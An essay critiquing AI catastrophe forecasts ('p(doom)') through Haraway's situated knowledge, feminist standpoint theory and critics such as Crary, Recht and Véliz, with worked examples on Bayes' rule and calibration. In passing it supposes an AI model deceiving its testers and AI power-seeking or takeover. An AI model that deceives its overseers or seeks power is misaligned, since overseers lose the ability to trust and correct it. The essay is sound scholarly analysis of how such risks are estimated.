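# Standpoint epistemology and situated knowledge as a critique of AI catastrophe forecasting

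## How AI catastrophe is forecast, and what situated knowledge and standpoint theory say

AI researchers, company executives and professional forecasters publish percentage estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom." The estimates vary in how they define the catastrophe and what time limit they set. Standpoint epistemology is a branch of feminist philosophy that grew out of Marxism in the 1970s and 1980s. Its proponents hold that people's social position affects what they can know, and that people with little power can be better placed than the powerful to understand how power works. Critics of AI forecasting have used these ideas, often without naming them, to argue that a p(doom) is treated as a neutral measurement but reflects the outlook of the small social group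 that produces it.

### What people have forecast

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger posted on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Alignment is the work of making such systems do what people intend. He put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". According to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he was backing up a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned in protest, and he added that present models pose little risk. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arising once AI systems begin to improve themselves. His estimate is fully specified, since he gave a probability, an event (the death of every human) and a time limit (around 2036), and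 presented it as his own view ("I personally think").

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about superintelligence, made a more extreme claim in 2025. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more or less its thesis, which is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with modern methods. The thesis includes no date or probability. The online essay *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* insists on this point, arguing that defending a claim is different from telling readers to believe it with more than 90% confidence. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay against quoting p(doom), does give a number for Yudkowsky, "roughly 95–100 percent", but doesn't say where he stated it. Yudkowsky dislikes talk of p(doom). In an exchange preserved in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*,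 a reader traced the habit to a particular post, and Yudkowsky denied that the post tried to give an absolute number.

Comparing a conditional claim like this with Hubinger's requires a second number, the probability that someone builds a superintelligence. A reader who fully accepts the book's conditional and gives even odds to a superintelligence by 2036 arrives at about a 50% chance of catastrophe by that date. A reader who also accepts it but expects governments to stop the work arrives near zero. The conditional itself rests on several judgments. Lawfare's review of the book singles out how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

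Much lower figures appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute asked a standing panel of experts, in May and June 2026, about a global catastrophe caused by AI. The experts gave it 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. In September the institute put a similar question to four leading AI models, defining a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The models' median answer was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050, and their separate answers for 2050 ran from 1.5% to 7.5%. (Taking a median is one form of pooling, which means combining several probabilities into one by a rule.)

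Hubinger and the panel disagree by more than the difference between 10% and 2%. Extinction is one way of killing a tenth of humanity, so anyone with consistent beliefs must consider the institute's catastrophe at least as likely as Hubinger's. The panel's forecast also covered a period more than twice as long. Spreading each risk evenly over its period is crude, but it makes the two comparable. It gives at least 1% a year for Hubinger's worse event and less than 0.1% a year for the panel's milder one. These annual rates differ by more than a factor of ten, even though everyone involved has thought about the matter.

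Published figures vary partly because forecasters are answering different questions. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute cites the same remark as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is a much stronger claim. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave "maybe 20%" within a single year, in a passage quoted in Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026). His estimate covers being dead, being enslaved, or being unable to live normally because of wars or released bioweapons. A newspaper reader who sees 10%, 20% and 25% in a row would naturally assume that they all refer to the same outcome over the same period.

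Experts still disagree after the questions are sorted out. Yann LeCun told Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*) that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He shared computer science's highest award with two researchers who are now deeply worried about AI. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, has called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable", but in the same answer he said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

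### A credence with no past cases

Each of these figures is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Many familiar probabilities are frequencies instead. In 1662, for example, the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to find that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. As the Cosmos Institute points out, anyone could redo his calculation from the same records. The only formal requirement for credences is coherence, which means that a person's probabilities must fit together. Someone who gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance must give its absence 90%. Two people can meet this requirement and still disagree widely about AI.

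They can also look at the same evidence and still disagree widely, because each begins from a prior, the credence someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a credence, you multiply your prior odds on a hypothesis by how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The product is your new odds. Suppose a laboratory catches an AI model deceiving its testers, and two people agree this is twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. If one started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, they would move to 2 to 99, which is about 2%. If the other started at 30%, or 3 to 7, they would move to 6 to 7, about 46%. The gap between them would grow from 29 percentage points to 44, even though they agree on the weight of the evidence. Enough shared evidence would eventually bring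 them together, but there has not been that much on AI extinction, so a good part of each published estimate still reflects the prior.

Researchers can test whose priors and judgment deserve trust on ordinary forecasts by comparing forecasters' answers to many questions with what happened. They look for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, such as 10% forecasts coming true one time in ten. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who did most to make this a discipline, told forecasters to name something measurable, set a deadline and wait. His research and that of others identified superforecasters, people selected for an unusually accurate record on short-range questions. However, calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, and an excellent record on elections and ceasefires is a reason to trust someone's extinction forecasts only to the extent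 that forecasting extinction takes the same skill.

This procedure fails for forecasts of extinction. Harford remarks drily that "set a deadline and wait" is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. Forecasting tournaments often grade yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. If the event is extinction, nobody is left to record the 0.81. Whenever someone is alive to keep score, extinction has not happened, so a forecast of 0% always beats one of 10%, and 10% always beats 50%, whether humanity was safe all along or survived by luck.

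Survival is evidence against a forecast of extinction, but only weak evidence at the probabilities most people quote. If one person gives extinction by 2036 a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, they give survival 99% and 90%. Reaching 2037 would then favor the first person's view by a factor of only 99 to 90, which would hardly move a fair-minded observer. Survival would be strong evidence against a very high forecast with a near date, such as 95%. The Cosmos Institute therefore goes slightly too far in treating every p(doom) as beyond correction by any outcome, though it is close to right for forecasts between 1% and 20%, where most of the public argument takes place.

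Forecasters who lack a track record on a question usually rely on a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. An insurer, for example, sets a new driver's premium using the accident records of similar drivers. AI has never caused an extinction, so forecasters need a broader class. The Cosmos Institute suggests "new technology going wrong", "species-level catastrophe" and an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, each of which gives a different probability. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this problem also affects people who don't treat probabilities as frequencies. The event itself doesn't determine which class it belongs to, so even someone who offers only a personal degree of belief must choose a class before applying past experience.

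Defenders of the numbers reply that people and governments must act under uncertainty whether or not it can be measured, and that a stated credence at least shows what someone is acting on. They can also point out that the Forecasting Research Institute asks its AI models about smaller harms from AI, measured in deaths, illness or economic damage, and that those questions will resolve in the normal way. Harford, who is otherwise unimpressed by p(doom), grants that we might learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones. That may be so, but inferring from a thousand deaths to eight billion requires a separate argument that data on the smaller losses can't provide.

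The data do not fix the probability of AI catastrophe, and the software engineer Jake Gold describes forecasters' figures as "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment" in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026). Gold says the people making these judgments are often young programmers with narrow expertise in alignment and no broad experience of biology, infrastructure, government or the ways complex systems fail. When the evidence does not settle a figure, it makes sense to look at who settled it, even if Gold's complaint could be put down to an older engineer's impatience with younger ones. Neither Gold nor the Cosmos Institute invokes feminist philosophy, but feminist philosophers of science had closely studied who settles what the evidence leaves open decades earlier, in sciences with far more evidence.

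### Haraway and the god trick

The phrase that critics of AI forecasting borrow most readily, the "god trick", comes from Donna Haraway, a historian of science who trained as a biologist. *Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988) starts from a dilemma among feminists who wrote about science. They had attacked the textbook picture of the scientist as a disembodied observer with no interests. Their strongest available argument was a strong form of social constructionism, the view that scientific claims are moves in a contest for power and that truth has little to do with who wins. Haraway had found this view useful and then alarming, because if every claim is a power move, so is the claim that women have been oppressed, or that a drug harms them. She wanted an account that admits how far all knowledge depends on history and still keeps "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real'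 world".

Haraway makes her argument through vision, which Western writers have long used as an image of knowledge detached from the body. Satellites, scanners and electron microscopes encourage this fantasy because they seem to show everything without any particular observer. Her example is a volume for the centenary of the National Geographic Society, with one chapter of photographs from outer space and another from inside the human body. The pictures of planets had reached the earth as digital signals, which technicians reassembled and coloured, but the book presented them as plain recordings of what is there. Haraway calls this the god trick, "seeing everything from nowhere". She adds that it works only for people whose own position nobody remarks on, and in the United States of the 1980s she took those people to be white men.

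Haraway counters that all seeing happens in some body or some machine. While walking her dogs, she wondered what the world is like to an animal with few cells for colour and an enormous apparatus for smell. An insect's compound eye and a spy satellite's camera each give a detailed picture, but each leaves out most of what the other takes in. None of them receives the world passively. A "location", in her sense, therefore includes the instruments, training and habits of attention through which somebody sees. A forecasting method would be part of a forecaster's location as much as their sex or nationality.

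Haraway argues that people can be objective even though everyone sees from somewhere, and that they do it by making their position visible rather than pretending to have none. "Only partial perspective promises objective vision", she writes, and her reason is accountability. If I tell you where I stand and what I am looking through, you can ask what I'm likely to miss, check from another position, and blame me if I was careless. Haraway calls claims to see from nowhere irresponsible in the literal sense, "unable to be called into account", because they give you no stated position to question. She means this to apply to the exact sciences as well as the social ones.

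Relativism, the view that all perspectives are equally good, fails the same test. Haraway describes it as "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". A relativist who says that every view is valid for the person who holds it also avoids taking a particular position, and excuses everyone else from answering for what they see. Haraway calls relativism the mirror twin of the claim to total vision and counts both as god tricks. In the dispute over AI, people tend to hear "your estimate depends on your position" as "any estimate is as good as any other", an inference Haraway rejects outright.

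Haraway does think some positions are better than others. People at the bottom have "a decent chance to be on to the god trick" because they have often experienced being left out of supposedly universal accounts. But she hedges this preference more heavily than those who cite her usually do. She argues that the views of the subjugated are not "innocent" and need the same criticism as any others. Even people who live at the bottom have to learn to see from there, and outsiders who claim to see from the position of the powerless risk romanticizing or appropriating it. She also argues that belonging to a group is not enough, because "identity, including self-identity, does not produce science", whereas critical positioning does.

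Haraway also argues that partial views do not add up to a complete one, which matters for anyone who hopes to correct a lopsided forecast by averaging. She opposes wholes "built out of summing and subsuming parts" and wants people in different positions to argue, translate and make connections while keeping their differences visible.

The argument gives a good reason to distrust a claim whose origin is hidden, since nobody can question it properly, but it does not show that such a claim is false or that a claim with a visible origin is true. Haraway also gives a rather specific reason for looking from below, which is that the powerless are quick to notice false claims to universality. Her essay does not discuss whether that helps anybody judge how a machine that doesn't yet exist will behave, and it mentions artificial intelligence only once, in a list of imaging technologies.

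### Standpoint theory

Haraway wrote partly in response to feminist standpoint theorists. She approved of their aims but doubted that there could be one feminist standpoint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces their idea to Hegel's story of the master and the slave. In it, the slave struggles with the master and works on the world, and so gains a self-understanding that leaves the slave better placed to grasp the relation between them. Marx, and later the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, replaced the slave with the industrial working class. Workers have an interest in finding out whom capitalism serves, and they deal every day with production itself, which owners know mainly as prices and profits.

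The political theorist Nancy Hartsock extended this argument to women. Women did most of the work of feeding, cleaning and raising children, as workers did the work of the factory, so they could notice human needs that men could overlook. Hartsock quotes a passage from Marilyn French's novel *The Women's Room* in which a woman washes a toilet used by three males, along with the floor and walls around it, and thinks of herself as face to face with necessity. The core of the theory is the idea that women know some things about a household, and perhaps about a society, because they clean it.

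Standpoint theory consists of three theses. According to the broadest, the thesis of situated knowledge, what people can know and how they weigh evidence depend on their social and bodily location. Terri Elliot gives the example of two people approaching a building. One sees an entrance, while the other, who uses a wheelchair, sees a great stack of stairs and no ramp. Neither is mistaken, and both could agree on the number of steps, but the first person could use that door for years without learning that the entrance is a barrier to some people.

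The bolder epistemic advantage thesis holds that some marginalized positions make it easier to know certain things, mainly about social power. The usual argument is that people without power have to understand the world of the powerful as well as their own. Māori in New Zealand had to learn English to get by under colonial rule, while the colonists had no comparable need to learn Māori. Similarly, a servant must know the employer's moods and rules, while the employer can ignore the servant's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, any standpoint theory must specify which position has the advantage, over which subjects, compared with whom, and why. Its first example is that car mechanics are better placed than car owners to know what is wrong with a car. The advantage that feminists usually claim for subordinate groups covers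 politically contested questions about their own subordination. Philosophers dispute even that claim, and extending it to the behaviour of a superintelligence would require a good deal of extra argument.

According to the achievement thesis, a standpoint must be won through political or intellectual struggle and does not come with group membership. A standpoint, in this vocabulary, is a critical perspective on power worked out from a group's social position, not the position alone. The philosopher Sandra Harding contrasts it with a mere perspective, which anyone can have by "opening one's eyes". Women had experienced violence in marriage for centuries before women's groups, comparing their experiences in the 1970s, came to treat it as a pattern with causes. People outside the group can take part in that kind of work, and people inside it can decline to. It follows that a pollster who adds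 more women or more Kenyans to a sample has collected more perspectives, and may not have collected any standpoint. (Lists of the theses vary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as its third claim a rule of method, that research on power should begin with the lives of the marginalized, and treats achievement as part of what the word "standpoint" means.)

Harding turned the theory into advice for scientists. Scientific checks such as replication and peer review are good at catching a bias that one researcher has and the next does not, but poor at catching an assumption that everyone in the field shares, since the colleague who repeats the experiment makes the same assumption. Harding concluded that the ordinary notion of objectivity is too weak. Her alternative, strong objectivity, requires inquirers to examine their own social position as critically as their evidence. One way to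 do this is to start from the lives of people outside the group of inquirers and look for questions nobody had thought to ask.

Primatology provides an example. Influential field studies of baboons in the 1950s and 1960s described troops as organized around competing males, with females in the background. Observers tended to record whatever caught their attention, and fights between males are conspicuous. In 1974 Jeanne Altmann, who studied baboons in Kenya, published a comparison of sampling methods that explained how this habit biased the results. She recommended watching one chosen animal at a time for a fixed period, whatever it was doing. As researchers, many of them women, spent a fair share of their time watching females, they found that families of related females form the lasting core of a troop, because most males leave when they grow up. Altmann's argument was about sampling, not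 politics, but the mistake was of the kind Harding describes. Observers shared a sense of what was worth watching, and repeating the studies with the same methods would have confirmed the mistaken picture. The philosopher Laura Ruetsche has suggested that a feminist standpoint might consist partly in a trained ability to recognize evidence of this sort.

The case also shows that strong objectivity needs observations that can test the new account. The changed position suggested a question, and anyone who doubted the answer could go back and watch the baboons. A critic can examine the position of someone who gives a p(doom) just as closely and find an assumption that all the forecasters share, such as that a sufficiently intelligent system would seek power. Parts of that assumption can be tested on present models, but the final figure cannot, so the critic may end up with a well-founded suspicion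 of the figure and no corrected one to replace it.

In 1986 Harding divided feminist philosophy of science into three schools: standpoint theory, feminist empiricism and feminist postmodernism. Feminist empiricists keep the ordinary standards of evidence and rely on the way science is organized to guard against bias. If people with different biases have to answer to one another, the community can weed out errors that no individual would notice. Feminist postmodernists doubt that "women" have enough in common to share a standpoint, and instead describe many shifting perspectives that people can learn to move between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Haraway among the postmodernists, while the other encyclopedia counts her among the standpoint theorists, and her essay supports both classifications. The disagreement matters less than it once did because the schools have converged.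 The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the philosopher Alison Wylie, who reported a consensus in 2003 that no group has a fixed nature that makes its members think alike and that no standpoint earns automatic trust. A standpoint can still sometimes give an advantage on particular problems, but someone must demonstrate that advantage case by case.

Haraway and Harding were not writing about probabilities of extinction, so anyone who applies their work to p(doom) is reconstructing an argument they did not make, and has to decide whether it discredits the numbers or only the narrow group that produces them. Some of Haraway's remarks count against the numbers themselves. She objects to making everyone translate into one standard language, and a rule that worries about AI count only when expressed as percentages would be a fair example. Her refusal to sum partial views would also apply to a median of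 expert estimates. Other passages are compatible with the numbers. She writes that "only the god trick is forbidden", and Hubinger's estimate, which includes his name and a time limit, is easier to trace to a particular person than most of what appears in a scientific journal. Forecasters could at least try to meet Harding's demand by examining the assumptions they all share and working with people who start from different social positions.

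## The case that the estimates claim a view from nowhere

Ten years before Hubinger's post, Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, tried to explain why superintelligence frightened some people much more than others. In the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (2016), she wrote that the loudest voices on the subject were "affluent white men" and that, "perhaps for them", the biggest threat was the rise of "an artificially intelligent apex predator". For people who already faced bias, she wrote, "the threats are here". Boing Boing quoted the passage alongside a list of such threats, including racist sentencing software, biased hiring tools and automated terrorist watchlists.

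This account of fear is plausible and doesn't require any disagreement about probability. Suppose two people each think there is a 1% chance that superintelligence will kill them. One is a well-paid programmer with no larger worry. The other also faces a 5% chance of dying from an illness that a richer person could afford to treat. Superintelligence comes first on the programmer's list of dangers and second on the other person's, although both give it the same probability. Crawford also complained in the New York Times that "this hand-wringing is a distraction" from discrimination. That complaint is about attention and money, and it could be right even if every published estimate were accurate.

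The charge applies to the estimates themselves only if there is some way for a comfortable life to change what a person considers likely. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, suggests that equating intelligence with dominance encourages people to fear superintelligence. Someone who has risen in the world by being clever may assume that something cleverer would rise above them. A forecaster who assumes this will give a higher p(doom) than one who asks why a clever machine would want to rule anybody. Crawford's passage doesn't mention standpoint theory, but with Cave's addition we can reconstruct it as a case of the thesis of situated knowledge, since a person's place in society would then affect their estimate.

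### Crary on the god's-eye view

The philosopher Alice Crary gives a reason to think that including forecasters with more varied lives would not be enough to make the numbers sound. She criticizes effective altruism, a movement that Oxford philosophers began around 2010. It urges people to spend their money and time where they will do the most good, and to use measurement and calculation to find out where that is. One of its standard units is the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in perfect health as 1 and a year in poor health as less. A donor can use it to compare sparing ten people from AIDS with sparing a hundred from severe arthritis.

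In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Crary (2021) objects to the detached position from which donors are meant to make these comparisons. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called this position "the point of view of the universe". Crary uses the phrase "god's eye moral epistemology" for the theory that we learn what is good by standing back from every particular attachment. Philosophers had long complained that such impartiality is too demanding, because it requires people to treat their own families and projects as no more important than anyone else's. Crary thinks the worse problem is that it leaves people unable to see what is good.

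She draws on the mid-twentieth-century Oxford philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. In their view, words like "cruel" or "generous" can describe something real that only a person with the right sensitivity will notice. In Murdoch's best-known example, a woman thinks her son's wife vulgar and childish. She makes herself look again, more fairly, and comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and fresh, although the younger woman has behaved the same way throughout. Murdoch thought the second impression could be the more accurate one. The mother-in-law reached it by caring more about being just to her daughter-in-law, while a detached observer might have kept the first impression.

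If Murdoch is right, people who set aside their sensitivities in order to be neutral give up something they need to judge well. They still have to reach a verdict, and Crary says they end up reading into the situation features of "whatever moral position we happen to favour". They don't notice because they believe they have a view from nowhere. Crary thinks the values are objective and that some people see them better than others, so she is not a relativist about them.

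Crary's main illustration is Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that rates animal charities by the movement's methods. Of the nine organizations with its top two ratings in 2019, at least eight worked on farmed animals, and six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The group said on its website that it was more confident in its assessments of short-term welfare work than in those of attempts to change the whole system. Crary says such raters undervalue work they can't easily count, such as vegan organizations' outreach to Black and Brown neighbourhoods in the United States through churches and local markets. On her reading, the evaluators thought they were measuring good impartially, but their method led them to prefer reforms that leave the meat industry in place. One year's ratings from one group can't establish this. An evaluator might favour short-term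 projects, perhaps rightly, because there is better evidence that they work.

Crary's phrase recalls Haraway's god trick, but her argument comes from Murdoch and her colleagues. Crary comes closest to standpoint theory when she cites the philosopher Charles Mills and others for the idea that a just understanding of an unjust society must draw on appreciating what marginalized people suffer. She is also sceptical of the movement's efforts to recruit a wider range of members, because newcomers who believe that all social understanding depends on perspective would have to give up that belief to take part, since the movement's method assumes the opposite.

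In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), Crary extends the argument to longtermism, the view that protecting the very distant future, in which trillions of people may live, is a leading moral priority today and perhaps the first. She argues that longtermists inherit the same defect because they add up wellbeing across thousands of centuries from the same detached position. They also assume that each additional happy person makes the world better. Crary thinks the question of whether this is true has no sensible answer in the abstract, and that the calculations built on it are empty. She says her objections are "not at base" about the founders being white men at an elite university, though she finds that troubling too.

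At one point Crary takes up probability estimates by Toby Ord, one of the founders of both movements. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord gave AI about a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) within a century, and climate change about 1 in 1,000. He rated climate change lower partly because he thought environmental damage was unlikely to wipe out humanity directly and more likely to cause political turmoil that leads to some other disaster. Crary asks why that should make climate change less urgent than a robot takeover. She suspects it is because AI, considered in isolation, looks like a problem that longtermists have the tools to address.

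If a drought starts a war, and the war pushes two governments into deploying an AI system they don't understand, someone has to decide whether to count the resulting catastrophe under climate or under AI. Ord's book has a category for such indirect contributions, "risk factors", so the method doesn't have to leave them out. But anyone who reads only the headline numbers will see a hundredfold difference between the two risks and may not realize how much of it depends on that decision.

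### Percentages that look like measurements

Other critics apply the charge of false detachment to the numbers themselves. In *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) observe that writers on existential risk use "rational" to mean quantified, with a probability theory like that of insurers but without insurers' records of past cases. In the book's chapter *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, they call "the undertheorized difference between unlikely and impossible" a basic feature of the field.

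The difference between a tiny risk and no risk matters greatly to a longtermist. Suppose ten trillion people will live if humanity survives, and a research grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The grant then saves ten million lives on average, more than almost any hospital could. If the catastrophe it guards against is impossible, the grant saves nobody. No available evidence can distinguish a one-in-a-million danger from an impossible one, so whether the grant is expected to save ten million lives or none depends on the judgment of whoever estimates the probability.

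However, the objection has much less force against the p(doom)s that people usually quote. A 10% chance that everyone dies amounts, on average, to 800 million deaths among people alive now. You can find that alarming without counting future people or accepting longtermism. Schuster and Woods criticize the field's reliance on statistical models, but they would keep some "calculative reason" in assessing existential risks. They base their criticism on existentialist writers such as Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon, who began from the experience of people with particular bodies. They also argue that societies expose some bodies to far more danger than others.

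AlgorithmWatch, a European organization that investigates automated decisions, makes the complaint in more practical terms. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accuse longtermists of "false precision". They say that expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, works best with frequencies from repeated trials such as coin tosses, whereas a survey of AI researchers collects personal opinions about something unprecedented. This is doubtful as theory, because in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage built a version of expected utility on personal degrees of belief, which many economists and philosophers now treat as standard. But Loi, Müller and Spielkamp are right that the two kinds of probability look the same on the page. A reader who sees "5%" beside a disease and "5%" beside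 an AI catastrophe cannot tell from the figures that the first comes from thousands of patients and the second from a questionnaire.

Loi and colleagues also describe an "illusion of neutrality". A calculation about extinction seems politically neutral because nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. But rights and dignity are hard to add up, so people who compare options by adding tend to leave them out. Loi and colleagues suspect a similar bias in the probabilities. In their example, human rights violations weaken democracy, and the weakened democracy fails to coordinate and so fails to deal with some existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, and think longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model.

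Forecasters can fairly reply to the example that if each of three steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 12%, and each further step lowers it. Detail makes a long story sound convincing but also makes it less probable. Still, there may be hundreds of such sequences, each unlikely, and a forecaster who models only the short ones could miss most of the total probability. The paper concedes that it would take empirical research to show how common this bias is.

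The computer scientist Ben Recht is much ruder about forecasts of catastrophe. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) compares the people around him in the San Francisco Bay Area to earlier groups who expected the end of the world, and says that computers have given them a new tool, an "illusory objectivity through charts, numbers, and simulations". His precedent is the population scare of the 1970s. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had predicted mass famine from rough calculations, and *The Limits to Growth* then used a computer model called World3 to support similar fears, which made them look scientific.

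Recht borrows the phrase "technologies of hubris" from Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the place of science in politics. She applies it to formal risk assessments and forecasts because they make an uncertain future seem controllable by quantifying it. Once experts have turned a public decision into a technical one, people who can't speak the technical language have no standing to object, even if the decision will change their lives. This may be the hardest objection to numerical forecasts to answer, since it would apply even to an accurate one.

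The charge of illusory objectivity is less secure. Recht is more sympathetic to climate activists, who also rely on simulations, and he notes that their models are consistent with centuries of climate evidence. By that reasoning, a chart is misleading only when too little evidence supports the simulation behind it. Many p(doom)s have no chart or simulation behind them. Hubinger gave his in a social media post. Recht's description better fits *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, with projections of computing power and research speed.

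Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026) a week after Hubinger's post, when dozens of journalists had asked her to comment on the latest warnings. She names nobody, and her example is a chance of more than 10% that AI destroys humanity by 2030, a much nearer date than Hubinger's. She advises readers to ask who is making a prediction, whether "their very peculiar social context" might blind them, and what data supports it. She says the answers often weaken a prediction quickly. More radically, she advises refusing the question of how dangerous AI is. She would rather ask how dangerous the companies are and what future people want to build. Those questions may be a better use of a citizen's time, but declining to estimate a risk does not show that it is small.

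### Numbers and experience in AI ethics

Recht and Jasanoff's claim that using numbers excludes people is partly about how institutions behave, which researchers can investigate. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder 2024) does so for AI ethics, the work of finding and reducing the harms of AI products, though not for forecasting. Between early 2021 and late 2023, Widder interviewed 75 people remotely, most of them in companies and the rest in open source projects, universities and activist groups. He chose some for their roles and found others through earlier participants. Fifty-seven were men, 13 were women, four were non-binary and one declined to answer. Most interviews lasted about an hour and followed no fixed list of questions, and Widder drew his themes from the transcripts afterwards.

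He found that ethics work had low status among engineers but gained some when it looked quantitative. One engineer disliked filling in model cards, the documents that describe an AI model's uses and limits, because another person might answer the questions differently. His team was automating the cards so that software would be "objectively looking at it". People who spoke from experience often did worse. A woman of colour who worked on virtual reality asked her team to let users change the colour of the white hands they saw in the headset. She cited papers on the benefits of diversity, then told colleagues what it was like to see white hands in place of her own. They replied that nobody had asked for the feature, and the team made the hands grey.

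The case doesn't quite show that quantitative arguments succeed where appeals to experience fail, since the published papers failed too. Widder didn't count how often each kind of argument succeeded, and his sample doesn't show how common the pattern is across the industry. Still, it's possible that in forecasting, someone who has watched an institution ignore warnings knows something relevant to catastrophe but goes unheard because that knowledge isn't expressed as a percentage.

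Widder cites Haraway and uses the phrase "view from nowhere". Like her, he does not reject objectivity. He objects to the special authority given to numbers, but he also gives examples of people who used statistics to document oppression. He recommends "humble technical practices", which make their limits plain.

### Social position and money

Several of these critics slide from a forecaster's social position to the forecaster's financial interests. Véliz asks about social context and conflicts of interest in consecutive sentences, and a few paragraphs later she portrays the typical forecaster as an executive selling a product. Recht begins with illusory objectivity and ends by calling the scenarios "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what AI companies want to build. Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a convenient worry for those companies, because they keep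 profiting if AI stays under control, and no one will be left to care about lost profits if it doesn't. O'Sullivan (2025) writes almost entirely about power in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He calls it "politics masked as predictions" when executives warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology, and says this makes them look like indispensable guardians.

A financial interest gives someone a reason to want others to believe a claim, whereas a social position affects what they find believable. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in protest, no longer draws a salary from an AI company, but he presumably still has the same training and many of the same friends. A retired bus driver whose pension is invested in AI shares has a financial interest in the industry but doesn't share its culture. The remedies also differ, because a judge who owns shares in a company can step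 aside from the case, but people have no similar way to set aside their upbringing.

A forecaster's interests are also a poor guide to whether an estimate is too high or too low. A company preparing to sell shares may gain if its product sounds powerful but lose if it sounds lethal. A researcher may depend on funders who take extinction seriously, and Loi and colleagues report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Recht's version even gives the forecasts some support. If the forecasts are really the plans of companies with trillions of dollars to spend, they are better evidence of what will happen than numbers from nowhere.

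Crary separates the two claims more carefully than the others do. She calls the journalists' criticism of longtermism's rich donors "correct as far as it goes" but "desperately incomplete", because she thinks the method would be defective regardless of how its users got their money.

### The argument in steps

With money set aside, it is possible to reconstruct a single argument from these writers. None of them states all of it.

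1. The evidence does not fix the probability of AI catastrophe, so any estimate depends heavily on the forecaster's judgment about which dangers are plausible and which comparisons are apt.
2. That judgment depends on the forecaster's social position, including their experience, their training and what the people around them take seriously.
3. Expressing the judgment as a percentage hides its dependence on position and gives it the authority of a measurement.
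4. When people treat a judgment from one position as a measurement, they cannot properly question it, and they mistake one group's outlook for everyone's.
5. More careful or more varied forecasters would not cure this, because the fault comes from turning the judgment into a detached number.
6. Therefore estimates of p(doom) do not deserve the authority that people give them, and public decisions should not rest on them.

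AlgorithmWatch provides most of the support for step 1, and Crawford and Véliz suggest step 2. Recht argues for step 3, and Widder's interviews give it some support. Step 4 is Haraway's point about accountability, and step 5 adapts Crary's doubts about inclusion. Widder would reject step 5, as would AlgorithmWatch, which is willing to borrow forecasting methods if they don't displace questions of justice.

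Only some percentage estimates have unclear origins. Hubinger's figure is signed, so its origin is fairly clear, but a panel's median is more anonymous because it may not be the considered view of any single member. A verbal estimate can be just as unclear about the position behind it. An official who writes that AI "poses a serious risk" is also judging from a particular standpoint, and a critic will find the exact meaning of that phrase harder to establish than that of "10% by 2036".

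Even if every step holds, the argument doesn't establish whether the danger is large or small. A comfortable life might lead programmers to exaggerate the threat from a rival intelligence, but it might equally lead them to underestimate how badly institutions fail, since institutions have mostly treated them well.

### From judging value to judging likelihood

Step 5 needs more support than Crary provides. Her argument is about recognizing what is good or just, while a p(doom) is an estimate of what will happen. Whether a death was unjust may depend on history that a detached observer would miss, but such history has no bearing on whether everybody is dead. A person could agree with all of Crary's criticisms of effective altruism and still give extinction by 2036 a 10% chance.

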